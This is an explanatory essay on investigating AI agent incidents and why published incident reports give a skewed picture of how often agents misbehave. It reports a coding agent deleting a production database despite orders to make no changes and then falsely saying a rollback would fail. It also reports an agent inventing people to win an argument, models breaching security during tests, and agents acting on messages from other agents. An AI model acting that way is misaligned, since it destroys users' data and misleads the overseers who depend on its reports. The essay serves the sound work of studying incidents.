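AISI and Anthropic had stored transcripts of their incidents and staff whose job is to investigate models. A faulty coding agent more often harms a customer who has only a chat window. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, a website for people who examine such cases, gives a deleted production database as an example and notes that these investigations have no established methodology or shared standard of evidence.

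The best-known deletion happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company that also hosts its customers' finished software. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. It still deleted the production database, the live copy that the application uses, and lost records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The missing data revealed the deletion, and Lemkin posted the agent's explanations online as he questioned it.

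The agent admitted deleting the data, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores the database to an earlier state, wouldn't work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

The agent said it had deleted the database because it panicked after seeing empty query results. Call records could show whether any queries had come back empty just before the deletion. They couldn't confirm that the agent panicked, a claim it made afterwards in reply to an upset customer. A better test would be to rerun the agent from the same point with normal query results and count how often it still deleted the database.

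Most of the public evidence is Lemkin's posts and Replit's replies. The company doesn't appear to have published the call records or the database log, which would identify the statement that removed the data and the number of rows it affected. The public accounts also don't show whether the deletion went through MCP. The agent worked inside Replit's own platform and may have used a built-in tool or a shell, in which case an MCP recorder would have had no entry for the deletion.

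Masad responded by separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on the code couldn't reach the live data. This fix doesn't depend on knowing why the agent deleted the database, because it would work equally well if the agent had misread an instruction, ignored one or misjudged what a command would do.

### Which incidents become public

A single well-documented incident can prove that something is possible. Before July 2026, a company might reasonably have doubted that an agent would invent several people to win an argument with a programmer, and now it can't. An incident can also refute a general claim, such as the claim that a model will stop once it has been told that its target is real. With reruns, it can provide evidence about causes. But a collection of incident reports is poor evidence of how often agents misbehave, because a case has to pass through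 several filters before anyone outside can read about it:

published cases = cases that occurred × share detected × share of those disclosed

Suppose that agents cause 100 noisy incidents, which trigger network alarms, and 100 quiet ones, which look like normal traffic (these numbers are invented). Operators detect 80% of the noisy incidents and 10% of the quiet ones, and they disclose half of what they detect. The public then reads about 40 noisy incidents and 5 quiet ones, and would conclude that noisy incidents are eight times as common, when the two kinds are equally common.

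The detection rate also changes over time. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts, and AISI's incident led it to audit its past evaluations. By September, incidents involving models from Meta and Google were also public, as the references in Järviniemi and colleagues show. More capable models probably explain some of this increase, but some of the incidents were months old when they became public, so part of it must come from companies looking harder.

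Incident databases can make this worse if readers mistake an entry's date for the date of the event. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, is dated 1 September but covers events from April to July. It lists three affected organisations. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, which had happened in January, before the others.

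The published cases also come disproportionately from safety testing. Laboratories and government institutes store transcripts, employ people to read them and face pressure to publish what they find. AISI wrote in August that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is somewhat reassuring, but a small company that doesn't keep its agents' transcripts would have little evidence of such activity even if it occurred. The test conditions were also unusual, since the cyber tests ran without safeguards and asked the models to break into systems.

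Reports are more useful when they include the number of runs that investigators searched. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), which is far more informative than a count of 17 actions alone. The runs can't be treated as independent trials, however, because some agents followed messages that others had left, so one agent's misbehaviour may have caused another's. The rate also applies to one difficult exercise with an open internet connection and, in some runs, a faulty prompt, so it shouldn't be used to estimate the risk from an agent that chooses cooling rates for a factory.
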